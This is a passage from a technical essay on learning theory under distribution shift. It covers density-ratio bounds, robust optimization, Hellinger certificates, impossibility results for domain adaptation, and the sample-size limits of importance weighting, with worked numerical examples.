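E_Q[e] ≤ B·(KL(Q‖P) + ln 2)/ln(B/ε).

The three-class example gives (0.53 + 0.69)/6.91 = 0.18. This bound applies to heavier tails than the chi-square bound does. For the measurement whose standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, KL is only 0.22 and the bound is 0.13. But the bound now depends on the logarithm of the training loss, so reducing ε a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only halves it. The bound is vacuous once KL(Q‖P) reaches ln(B/ε) − ln 2, or 6.2 for ε = 0.001.

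Much of the looseness comes from the final simplification. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove that replacing the distributions P and Q by two coins, which land heads with probabilities ε/B and E_Q[e]/B, can't increase the divergence. The two coins therefore satisfy

KL(E_Q[e]/B ‖ ε/B) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

Solving this numerically gives the largest possible E_Q[e], which is 0.134 in the example. No smaller bound follows from ε, B and KL(Q‖P) alone, because a predictor that is completely wrong on 0.1% of training queries has this error if deployment makes each of those queries 134 times as frequent and reduces the frequency of all others by a common factor.

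Other bounds add a divergence term to the training loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Wang and Mao add √(2D), where D compares only the disagreements between models in a chosen class and never exceeds KL(Q‖P). They also add the smallest combined error that a single model can have on the two distributions, to allow for answers that differ between them. The √(2D) term does not shrink with ε, so when the shift is large, the bound stays large even for a predictor with almost no training error.

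### How the bounds compare

The table gives each bound for ε = 0.001 and B = 1. The small shift moves the mean of the normal distribution by 0.05.

| Bound | What it requires about the shift | Three classes | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | All of the ratios and their probabilities | 0.0144 | 0.00118 |
| Truncated, best M | How often deployment ratios exceed M | 0.0149 | 0.00125 |
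| Hölder, best α | A finite α-th moment of w | 0.047 | 0.00120 |
| Centred chi-square | A finite χ² | 0.053 | 0.0026 |
| Chi-square | A finite χ² | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Largest ratio | A finite W | 0.1 | Infinite |
| KL, solved numerically | A finite KL divergence | 0.134 | 0.0030 |
| KL, logarithmic formula | A finite KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The truncated bound does well in both cases because its threshold adapts to the shape of the ratio. The best Hölder power also adapts, rising from 2.7 for the three classes to about 74 for the small shift. A single divergence can have the same value for a moderate ratio on many queries as for an enormous ratio on a few, so its bound has to allow for both. A developer who can compute the ratios has little reason to use a divergence, except as a quick summary. Divergences are more useful when Q is unknown and the developer assumes only that Q lies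 within some distance of P.

### Choosing a predictor for the worst nearby distribution

*Distributionally robust optimization* starts from that assumption. It fixes a set of possible deployment distributions, often all those with a chi-square divergence below some limit, and looks for the predictor with the smallest worst-case average loss over the set.

For a given predictor, the centred bound usually gives the worst case exactly. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when w − 1 is proportional to e − ε, so the worst distribution has

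w(x) = 1 + √(χ²/Var_P(e)) · (e(x) − ε).

This works as long as no ratio is negative. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, state the condition and show that otherwise the true worst case is below the formula's value by at most χ² times the range of the loss. For the predictor with errors of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.505, and a limit of χ² = 2.68, the worst distribution makes common queries 0.84 times as frequent, occasional ones 2.3 times and rare ones 159 times, which gives an average loss of 0.0095. A limit on χ² therefore allows ratios above the 100 in the original example, provided that few queries have them.

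The worst-case loss is therefore the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Minimising that sum directly is difficult because the standard deviation is generally not a convex function of the model's parameters, so an optimiser may stop at a poor local minimum. The worst case over a fixed set of distributions is convex whenever the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong use this convexity in their 2016 paper to guard against unrepresentative samples, so they make the permitted divergence inversely proportional to the number of training examples. In their classification experiments, the method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

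Protecting against a real change in users requires a limit that doesn't shrink with more data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how to train models for such changes, including unknown subpopulations and unmodelled changes over time. They prove that robust models sometimes improve more slowly as the sample grows. On several real tasks, including fine-grained image recognition, the robust models often did better on unknown subpopulations and in the tail of the loss.

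The choice of divergence matters less when the permitted shift is small. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that most smooth divergences resemble chi-square near P = Q, so they also lead to a penalty on the variance. For larger shifts, the worst distribution can be implausible because it singles out exactly the queries that the predictor gets wrong. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) addresses this by requiring the ratio to be monotone along a chosen ordering of the queries.

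### Certificates for models treated as black boxes

The same inequalities can certify a finished model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the loss on every distribution within a chosen Hellinger distance H of the training distribution, where

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no query in common, so it remains finite when deployment contains new queries. The certificate uses only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, so it requires no access to the model's internal structure. It also covers the error rate, even though the error rate is not a smooth function of the model's output.

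Weber and colleagues treat the square roots of the probabilities in a distribution as the coordinates of a vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 − H², so a limit on H is a limit on the angle. For a classifier that is wrong on a share r of training queries, their formula simplifies to

deployment error ≤ sin²(arcsin √r + arccos(1 − H²)),

until the two angles add up to 90 degrees, when the bound reaches 1. An error rate of 10% could become 20% at H = 0.1, 32% at H = 0.2 and 46% at H = 0.3. Even a small distance permits a large relative increase. A deployment distribution that merely doubles the share of wrong queries, from 10% to 20%, is at a distance of only 0.1. The three-class example, with H = 0.33 and an average loss of 0.001, has a bound of 0.23, worse than any other bound in the table.

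In practice, a certificate must also account for sampling error in the finite test set. Weber and colleagues add margins to the measured mean and standard deviation so that the bound holds with 99% probability. With 10,000 test examples and an observed error rate of 10%, these margins raise the bound at H = 0.1 from 20.0% to 22.4%.

They computed certificates for an EfficientNet-B7 image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and for language models on Yelp reviews and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. This was the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind on ImageNet. To compare certified with actual losses, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class mix of Yelp and of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Some changes removed classes and others introduced unseen ones. The measured errors stayed within the certified range but well below its upper limit,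 since random changes are seldom the worst case. The certificate also covers all other changes within the same distance, including changes to the answers, so it is looser than necessary when only the mix of queries changes.

An experiment with coloured handwritten digits came closer to the limit. In the training data, digits 0 to 4 were green and digits 5 to 9 were red, and a classifier learned to separate the two groups by colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped, and the classifier failed on these. For a classifier with no training error, the formula reduces to the share of swapped digits. If 10% are swapped, H is 0.23 and the certified error is 10%, which is also the actual error of a classifier that relies entirely on colour.

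Other certificates measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the training inputs to turn them into deployment inputs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies this distance by a proven limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. This can give a useful bound for inputs absent from training if they are close to training inputs, but the limit has to be derived from the network's parameters. In a synthetic comparison, Weber and colleagues found that two earlier Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew deeper or wider, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

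Later work extends black-box certificates to organisations that can't pool their data. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) considers a network of clients, such as hospitals, each with its own data distribution. From the model's measured performance on some clients, it bounds the average loss on a different population of clients within a chosen divergence of the original one. The shift here is a change in how often each kind of client occurs.

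All of these certificates assume a limit on the distance, and that limit needs justification. Under covariate shift, unlabelled deployment queries are in principle enough to estimate H, but Weber and colleagues describe this as largely an open problem for realistic data. *ODD* (2025), which estimates a model's performance after a shift, notes that theoretical bounds usually cannot give deployment performance directly because divergences are hard to estimate. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead learns the density ratio with a neural network, weights each training loss by it, and then solves a two-coin KL inequality to account for sampling error. The inequality does not correct for errors in the learned ratios, which change the weighted loss itself.

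## Why the factor explodes where training mass was small

The density ratio has the training probability in its denominator, so it can become arbitrarily large on queries that were rare in training. In the three-class example, the rare class has a training probability of 0.0001. If a new group of users asks only queries from the rare class, each query has a ratio of 1/0.0001 = 10,000, and both W and 1 + χ² equal 10,000. With ε = 0.001 and a loss cap of 1, the simple bound is 10, the chi-square bound is 3.2 and the logarithmic KL bound is 1.4. Even the exact worst case equals the loss cap, so every bound is vacuous.

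No better proof could avoid this. A predictor that fails on every rare query and on nothing else has a training excess loss of only 0.0001. A predictor with an excess loss of 0.00011 on common queries and none elsewhere has about the same training average. The new users would find the first predictor always wrong and the second always right, but a developer who knows only the training average can't tell them apart.

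To guarantee the new users an average excess loss of at most 0.1, the developer would need an ε of at most 0.00001. Random testing may miss the problem, since a sample of 10,000 training queries has about a 37% chance of containing no rare query.

### Small shifts in many measurements

The ratio can also explode when no class of queries is obviously rare. Take the earlier example of a normally distributed measurement with standard deviation 1, and let its mean move from 0 to δ instead of to 0.05. The ratio, w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), is again unbounded, while the chi-square factor stays finite. Since the average of exp(tx) over a standard normal distribution is exp(t²/2),

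1 + χ² = E_P[w²] = E_P[exp(2δx − δ²)] = exp(2δ² − δ²) = exp(δ²).

For δ = 0.3 this is only 1.09. If a query consists of d independent measurements, each shifted by δ, its ratio is the product of the d separate ratios. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the factor becomes

1 + χ² = exp(dδ²).

Cortes and colleagues make the same point by saying that the Rényi divergence is additive. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.3. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the best possible test of whether a single query came from training or deployment, when both are equally likely. The last column gives the exact worst-case deployment loss for ε = 0.001 and B = 1.

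| Measurements d | Distance between the means | 1 + χ² | Accuracy of the best test | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 56% | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 68% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 3 | 8,100 | 93% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10³⁹ | 99.9999% | 1.00 |

The chi-square bound is already vacuous at 100 measurements, where the exact worst case is 0.46. At 1,000 measurements the exact worst case is vacuous too. A single measurement is weak evidence of whether a query came from training or deployment, but the sum of all d measurements becomes strong evidence as d grows, because the distance between the two means grows in proportion to √d. When d is large, the training distribution gives almost no probability to the region where nearly all deployment queries lie. The worst-case predictor is wrong on the 0.1% of training queries with the highest sums, and a predictor that can't concentrate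 its errors in this way has a smaller factor.

A change in spread can be worse than a change in mean. If both distributions have mean 0, with standard deviation σ_P in training and σ_Q in deployment, then Q(x)²/P(x) is proportional to

exp(−x²/σ_Q² + x²/(2σ_P²)).

The sum of this quantity over all x is finite only if the first term in the exponent outweighs the second, which requires σ_P to exceed σ_Q/√2. This is the threshold of 0.71 that Cortes and colleagues give. Above it,

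1 + χ² = σ_P² / (σ_Q·√(2σ_P² − σ_Q²)).

If the spread of the deployment distribution is 20% wider than that of the training distribution, the factor is 1.11 for one measurement and about 47,000 for 100 independent measurements. At 42% wider, the factor is infinite even for one measurement.

Cortes and colleagues also consider a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in deployment. Every density ratio is finite because the training density is positive everywhere. But a training set of 10,000 queries typically reaches only about 4 units from the mean, and 69% of deployment queries lie further out, where the developer has no data.

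If the deployment distribution is narrower than the training distribution, the ratio has a finite maximum of σ_P/σ_Q at the centre. Even in this favourable case, the maximum grows quickly with the number of measurements. If the training spread is 10% wider than the deployment spread, W is 1.1 for one measurement and about 14,000 for 100.

### Long texts

Ratios compound in the same way for text. A query to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The query's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so its density ratio is the product of the tokens' ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token query is 1.1 times as probable in deployment as in training, the query's ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

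Suppose that at each position, deployment users avoid certain tokens that account for one eleventh of the training probability, and otherwise write as the training texts do. The remaining tokens each become 1.1 times as probable. Deployment texts then come from a subset S of the training population, and the bound ε/P(S) is exact until it reaches the loss cap B. For ε = 0.001 and B = 1, it reaches the cap at 73 tokens. About one in 1,050 training texts of that length contains none of the avoided tokens, so a predictor could be wrong on all of these texts and still have an ε below 0.001.

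### Queries that training never produces

Errors on a query that never occurs in training, like the hiking club's question about the island, add nothing to ε, so the developer could reduce ε to 0 and still know nothing about those errors. The truncated bound is still useful if such queries make up 1% of deployment queries, but not if they make up most of them.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. A single irrelevant feature can cause it. If every training image has a black border and no deployment image does, the ratio is infinite for every deployment image, even though the border doesn't affect the right answer.

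### What a moderate ratio implies in high dimensions

Assuming that W is moderate is a much stronger assumption than it looks when there are many measurements, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Many standard methods for comparing people who received a treatment with people who did not require *strict overlap*, which means that, given everything recorded about a person, the chance of treatment must lie between some η and 1 − η. If the two groups are equally large, Bayes' theorem implies that the density ratio between them must lie between η/(1 − η) and (1 − η)/η. For η = 0.1, these limits are 1/9 and 9.

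Let P describe the untreated group and Q the treated one, and let b and W be the smallest and largest permitted ratios. The theorem limits the gap between the two groups' means, averaged over all d measurements:

average gap ≤ √(V·(1 − b)(W − 1)/d).

V is the largest variance under P of any weighted sum of the measurements whose squared weights add up to 1. For uncorrelated measurements with variance 1, V is 1, and the average gap must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof has three steps:

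1. The ratio lies between b and W, so (w − b)(W − w) is never negative. Averaging this product over P, where w averages 1, gives E_P[w²] ≤ W + b − Wb, and therefore χ² ≤ (1 − b)(W − 1).
2. Form the weighted sum of the measurements that points from one group's mean to the other's. Its averages under P and Q differ by the full distance between the two means, and its variance under P is at most V. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as in the centred chi-square bound, the distance is at most √(χ²·V).
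3. The average gap over d measurements is at most this distance divided by √d.

The argument still works with b = 0, when the developer assumes only an upper limit on the ratio. For W = 8 and uncorrelated measurements with variance 1, the average gap can't exceed 0.26 standard deviations with 100 measurements, or 0.084 with 1,000. For the average gap to reach 0.3 across 1,000 such measurements, W must be at least 91, whatever the shape of the distributions. The requirement is stricter for normal distributions. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if a single measurement is normal in both groups and the ratio is bounded in both directions, the two distributions must be identical.

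A similar result holds for the KL divergence, because a limit on the ratio also caps the divergence regardless of d. The divergence is a sum of one non-negative term per measurement, and each term is the information that measurement adds about the group beyond the earlier ones. The average term can therefore be no larger than the cap divided by d. For a text of 1,000 tokens with a W of 8, a ratio that is the same for every token can be at most 1.0021.

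Strongly correlated measurements are an important exception. With them, V can grow as fast as d, and the limit on the average gap need not shrink. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies of one measurement contain no more information than the original.

The other exception is a shift with a simple cause. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap in a few variables is enough if the remaining measurements give no further information about which group a person belongs to. If the hiking club's members phrase a question about a given town exactly as other users do, the ratio depends only on the town, and W would still be 8 for queries of any length. The ratios for individual tokens start to compound if club members also have their own way of writing.

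A developer can check for a large ratio by training a classifier to distinguish training queries from deployment queries. Under strict overlap, no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η. If the developer assumes only an upper limit W on the ratio, and the two kinds of query are equally common, accuracy can't exceed 1 − 1/(2W), because deployment queries make up a share 1/W of the training distribution. A classifier that is right 99% of the time implies that W is at least 50. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the ratio is small, because a better classifier might exist.

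Restricting a study to well-covered cases, which statisticians call trimming, can restore overlap but may discard most cases. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with a treatment probability between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best classifier divided by η. In the example with 1,000 shifted measurements, the best classifier is wrong about once in a million queries. With η = 0.1, at most about one query in 100,000 would remain, so a developer who limited the program to well-covered queries would have to reject almost all user queries.

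### Impossibility results

So far the predictor has been fixed. A learner that knows deployment differs from training might try to adapt, using labelled queries from training and unlabelled queries from deployment. Researchers call this *unsupervised domain adaptation*. Its theory mostly concerns yes/no classifiers, for which the excess loss is the error rate if each query has one right answer. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) states that accuracy in deployment cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, though well-chosen assumptions can make guarantees possible.

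*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives the basic construction. It uses evenly spaced, numbered points on a line. Training uses only the odd points, where the right answer is always 0, and deployment uses only the even points. In one possible world, the right answer to every even point is 1, and in another it is 0. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because each point has a single answer that never changes, and the learner receives exactly the same data in both. Any answer it gives on an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its deployment error rates in the two worlds sum to 1. In at least one world, the learner therefore has an error rate of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however many samples it receives.

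Placing the points closer together makes the two distributions arbitrarily hard to tell apart with a simple classifier, such as one that outputs 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Similarity in this sense is therefore not enough to bound the deployment error, even with covariate shift. A second common assumption is that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions. This rules out the world with alternating answers in the example, since no threshold classifier can reproduce them, but it is not enough by itself either. If all training points lie on the left with the answer 1 and all deployment points lie on the right, a threshold between the two groups and a threshold beyond both fit the training data equally well but disagree on every deployment point.

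Earlier work had shown that the two assumptions together guarantee success. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift can't replace either assumption and is redundant when both hold.

The odd and even points never overlap, so the density ratio is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a very small training probability would not change the phenomenon. If the even points together have a training probability of one in a billion, W is about a billion, and a learner with a million training examples will almost certainly see none of them. A predictor that is wrong on all the even points and right on the odd ones has an ε of one billionth, so W·ε is 1, which equals its deployment error.

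A small W does not make adaptation easy either. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove a lower bound for a task that looks almost trivial. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states the theorem, W is at most 2, and all deployment queries have the same right answer, either always 0 or always 1. A single labelled deployment query would settle which. Without one, no learner can guarantee an error rate of at most t, except with probability r, if the two samples together contain fewer than

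√((1 − 2(t + r))·N)

queries, where N is the number of possible queries and t + r is below 1/2.

Suppose half of the N queries have the answer 1 and half have the answer 0, in no discernible pattern. Training draws from all N queries, while deployment draws from only one of the halves. The learner can tell which half only if a deployment query also appears in its labelled sample. With 10,000 labelled training queries, 10,000 deployment queries and N = 10¹², the expected number of such matches is 0.0001. For t = r = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 775,000 queries in total. If queries consist of 100 yes/no features, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and the requirement rises to 8.7 × 10¹⁴.

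The bound W·ε still holds here. Ben-David (2012) stresses in his slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that if the ratio is bounded, any method that learns the training distribution to arbitrarily small error also learns the deployment distribution. A predictor with a training error of 0.01 would have a deployment error of at most 0.02. But because the answers follow no pattern, the learner must guess wherever it has not seen a label, and a training error of 0.01 would require labels for about 98% of all possible queries. The impossibility is in reaching a small ε, which the transfer bound assumes.

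Even if similar queries are assumed to have similar answers, the lower bound grows exponentially with dimension. In a second theorem of Ben-David and Urner, queries are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and points with different answers must be at least 1/λ apart. The lower bound then has (λ + 1)^d in place of N. For λ = 3 and t = r = 0.1, it is about 810,000 queries in 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ in 100.

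Some positive results hold under the same kinds of assumption. Given a limit on the density ratio and sufficiently regular answers, a learner can copy the answer of the nearest training query without deployment data, although the sample size needed for the guarantee again grows exponentially with d. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled deployment queries, which are often much cheaper than labels. Their method divides the space into small boxes, discards training examples from boxes that contain no deployment query, and fits a classifier to the rest. The number of labels needed then depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers, as in ordinary learning, and no longer on the number of possible queries.

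*Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that unlabelled deployment queries can be necessary when the classifier must come from a restricted class. Consider three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1, each making up a third of training. Deployment uses the middle point and one of the outer points, each half of the time. A classifier that splits the line in two can be right on the middle point and either outer point, but not on all three. The training data doesn't show which outer point deployment uses, so a learner without deployment queries may misclassify that point and be wrong half of the time. Its training error ε is 1/3 and W is 1.5, so W·ε exactly equals the deployment error of 1/2.

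*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves that if the density ratio is finite, efficiently learnable problems still need only a polynomial number of samples after the shift. That number may still rise by orders of magnitude. To reach a deployment error of 0.01 when W is 100, a learner can aim for a training error of 0.0001. If the required sample size is inversely proportional to the error, this takes 100 times as much data.

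All of these impossibility results describe the worst case, and Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that this gives too much importance to hard but rare problems. They assume a known probability distribution over possible tasks, where a task consists of P, Q and the right answers, and they measure a learner by its average error over tasks. The best learner gives each deployment query the answer that is most probable in light of the data. Its average error is

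1 − E_Q[probability of the most probable answer].

Unlimited data removes all uncertainty about queries that training covers, so any remaining error comes from queries it doesn't cover. If the two worlds of the odd and even points are equally likely beforehand, the best learner is still wrong half the time on average. If instead the world where every answer is 0 has a 90% probability, the best learner answers 0 and has an average error of 10%.

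Dong and colleagues also use the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of uncertainty, to derive a lower bound on every learner's error. For yes/no questions, the error is at least U²/4 + e², where U is the average entropy in bits over deployment queries and e is the error of the best learner. With two equally probable worlds, U is 1 and e is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the best learner's error. If one world has a probability of 90%, the bound is 0.065, below the best learner's error of 0.1.

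## Estimating deployment loss and the density ratio from samples

A developer who has labelled training queries and knows the density ratio can estimate the deployment loss directly instead of assuming the worst case. Let ℓᵢ be the predictor's raw loss on the i-th of n queries drawn from P. The estimate is the weighted average

L̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓᵢ.

Each term has expected value E_P[w·ℓ] = E_Q[ℓ] by the change-of-distribution identity. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the deployment loss L if the right answers stay the same and training covers every deployment query. Statisticians call this method *importance weighting*.

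The weighted average estimates raw loss, which includes unavoidable loss as well as excess loss. If a developer compares two predictors on the same queries, the unavoidable part cancels, so the difference between their weighted averages estimates the difference in their excess loss at deployment.

Shimodaira's method for training models that are too simple to express the truth uses the same weights. It multiplies each training example's log-likelihood by w(x), as Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues explain in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008). For a forecaster that must quote one number for both towns, weighting changes the forecast from 0.35 to 0.7. Critics have concluded that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that very complex models have a huge variance, so a developer still has to choose a moderate one.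 Developers usually choose by testing candidates on held-out training data, but this test is biased unless they weight the losses.

### How much a weighted sample is worth

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the variance of the weighted average:

Var(L̂) = (E_P[w²ℓ²] − L²)/n.

If the developer divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, the variance becomes approximately E_P[w²(ℓ − L)²]/n. Suppose that the squared deviation (ℓ − L)² is unrelated to the ratio. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and the variance is (1 + χ²)·Var(ℓ)/n. A sample of m labelled queries taken directly from deployment would have a variance of Var(ℓ)/m. The two are equal when

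m = n/(1 + χ²).

The *effective sample size* of n training queries is n/(1 + χ²). In the three-class example, 1 + χ² is 3.68, so 10,000 training queries are equivalent to about 2,700 deployment queries. Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the observed weights as (Σw)²/Σw². For bounded functions, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives both sufficient and necessary sample sizes in terms of 1 + χ².

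The rule can be far too optimistic when losses are largest where the ratio is largest. The earlier predictor has losses of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.505 on the three classes. If losses don't vary within a class, almost all the variance comes from the rare class, where each query has a weight of 100. An estimate from 10,000 training queries is then only about as precise as one from 100 deployment queries. Its standard error is 0.005, while the deployment loss is 0.0078.

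### Guarantees with known weights

Cortes and colleagues analyse how far the weighted average can be from the deployment loss when the weights are known and losses lie between 0 and 1. If the largest ratio W is finite, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

W·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For W = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.36, so the bound is vacuous. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. Because the second moment of w is 1 + χ², the second moment of the weighted loss can't exceed 1 + χ² either, and this leads to

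L ≤ L̂ + 2W·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2(1 + χ²)·ln(1/δ)/n).

The margin falls to 0.067. W now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, so a large maximum increases the margin much less. Cortes and colleagues add the logarithm of the number of predictors to ln(1/δ) so that the bound holds for every predictor in a finite class at once, and one can be chosen after seeing the data. For a million predictors, the margin is 0.22.

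The variance bound also improves when the deployment loss is small. Since w·ℓ is at most W, the second moment of the weighted loss is at most W·L. For the predictor with a deployment loss of 0.0078, this bound is 0.78 instead of 3.68. Hölder's inequality gives intermediate bounds that use higher moments of w.

If W is infinite but χ² is finite, a guarantee is still possible. The weighted loss is then unbounded, so Cortes and colleagues first divide its error by the root of its second moment. They write the average loss as an integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Known results on how quickly observed frequencies approach probabilities then control every threshold together. The resulting margin is

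2^(5/4) · √(1 + χ²) · ((p·ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ))/n)^(3/8),

where p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of predictors is. Weighting doesn't change p as long as no weight is zero. For the small shift of a normal mean from 0 to 0.05, with p = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.41 at 10,000 samples and 0.085 at a million. The exponent 3/8 means that halving the margin takes more than six times as many samples, compared with four times for the usual square root. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* traces the exponent to a simplification that replaces a logarithmic factor with a power, and Cortes and colleagues say that a less readable version of the bound converges faster.

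They also prove a lower bound. If W is finite, n is at least W²/χ² and the class contains a predictor that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed positive probability the weighted average for some predictor in the class is off by

√(χ²/(4n)).

For the three classes and 10,000 samples, this is 0.008. The dependence on χ² therefore comes from weighting itself, not from the proofs.

An experiment with two-dimensional queries shows the practical difference between a finite and an infinite χ². Training queries came from two equally likely normal clusters centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and deployment queries from clusters centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The right answer was positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The available classifiers were straight lines touching the circle, so none could be perfect and the weights affected which one did best.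 In this setup, χ² is finite only when the training clusters have more than 0.71 times the spread of the deployment clusters. At 0.75 times the spread, weighted training converged fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and it varied widely over the 40 runs.

Cortes and colleagues attribute such failures to the extreme points of a sample. In their example with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the furthest of n training points has a weight of order n^0.99, which is nearly as large as the expected sum of all the weights, n. A few points then determine which classifier training selects.

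### Sample sizes set by the KL divergence

The variance can also overstate the number of samples needed, because very rare, enormous weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample of about exp(KL(Q‖P)) is necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the ratio is nearly constant across deployment queries. A typical deployment query then has a ratio near exp(KL(Q‖P)), so such queries are rarer in training by that factor, and a much smaller sample will probably contain none of them.

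If ln w has a standard deviation of s over deployment queries, their theorem puts the required sample size within a factor of order exp(s) of exp(KL). For the 100 normal measurements that each shift by 0.3, KL is 4.5 and s is 3, so exp(KL) is 90 and exp(s) is 20. The chi-square factor is 8,100. With 1,000 measurements, exp(KL) is about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is far below the chi-square factor of 10³⁹ but still too many samples to collect.

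Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. They study estimates of the probability of an event A in a sequence of increasingly hard problems, and ask when the estimate divided by the true value converges to 1. In terms of P and Q, it does so if and only if

w(x)/(n·Q(A)) → 0

in probability, where x is a deployment query drawn from A. For the rare class, w is 100 and Q(A) is 0.01, so the expression is 10,000/n. The sample must be much larger than 10,000, which is the average number of training queries it takes to see one rare query. When ln w fluctuates without an upper limit, as it does for normal measurements, no fixed multiple of s added to KL in the exponent is enough.

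### Failures that leave no trace in the sample

Beh and colleagues also point out that the estimate is zero if the event never appears in the sample, which happens with probability (1 − P(A))ⁿ. A sample of 1,000 training queries has about a 90% chance of containing none from the rare class.

The earlier predictor, with losses of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.505, has a true deployment loss of 0.0078. If a sample contains no rare queries, the weighted average is about 0.0027, and the standard error estimated from the spread of the observed terms is 0.0002. Most other samples contain exactly one rare query, which alone adds 100 × 0.505/1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only because occasional large overestimates balance frequent underestimates.

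The absence of the rare class is hard to detect from the weights. They should average 1, and without the rare class they average 0.99, a difference smaller than the ordinary sampling variation of about 0.04. The effective sample size calculated from the observed weights is about 365, higher than the true value of 272.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is unreliable in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below the tolerance, whatever P, Q and the loss are. Their upper bound on this sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. In their practical example, P is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Q is the distribution when the probability of heads is 0.7. The weights should average 1, so the true error can be seen.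 In a simulation with up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, which gave a false impression of convergence.

They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated samples. A share below about 0.01 indicates that no single query dominates. This check works in the coin example, but they construct a case where it fails. Training draws uniformly from N points, while deployment draws the last point about half of the time and the others equally often the rest of the time. The last point has a ratio of (N + 1)/2 and every other point has a ratio of 1/2. Until the sample includes the last point, all the weights are equal and every check on them passes.

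No cleverer estimator avoids the problem. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, study the same task in decision-making, where a developer uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. They construct two worlds that differ only in the value of one rare outcome, which is positive in one and negative in the other. If the outcome never appears in the sample, any estimate is wrong in at least one world. When χ² is finite and at least 2, their theorem gives an error of at least

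B·√((1 + χ²)·ln(1/δ)/(6n))

with probability at least δ, for δ below 1/4 and a large enough n.

Unlabelled deployment queries can reveal a class that is absent from the labelled data. A sample of 1,000 deployment queries would contain about ten rare ones, and the chance that it contains none is below one in 20,000. A developer who compares this sample with the labelled data could therefore notice the missing class, but would still not know the loss on it.

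### Learning the ratio

Developers seldom know the ratio w and usually estimate it from unlabelled samples of both distributions. Sugiyama and colleagues advise against estimating the two densities and dividing, because density estimation is hard when queries have many measurements. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* objects that the ratio is also a density, so it is just as hard to estimate in general. Estimating the ratio directly does help when it is simpler than either distribution, for example when it depends only on the town.

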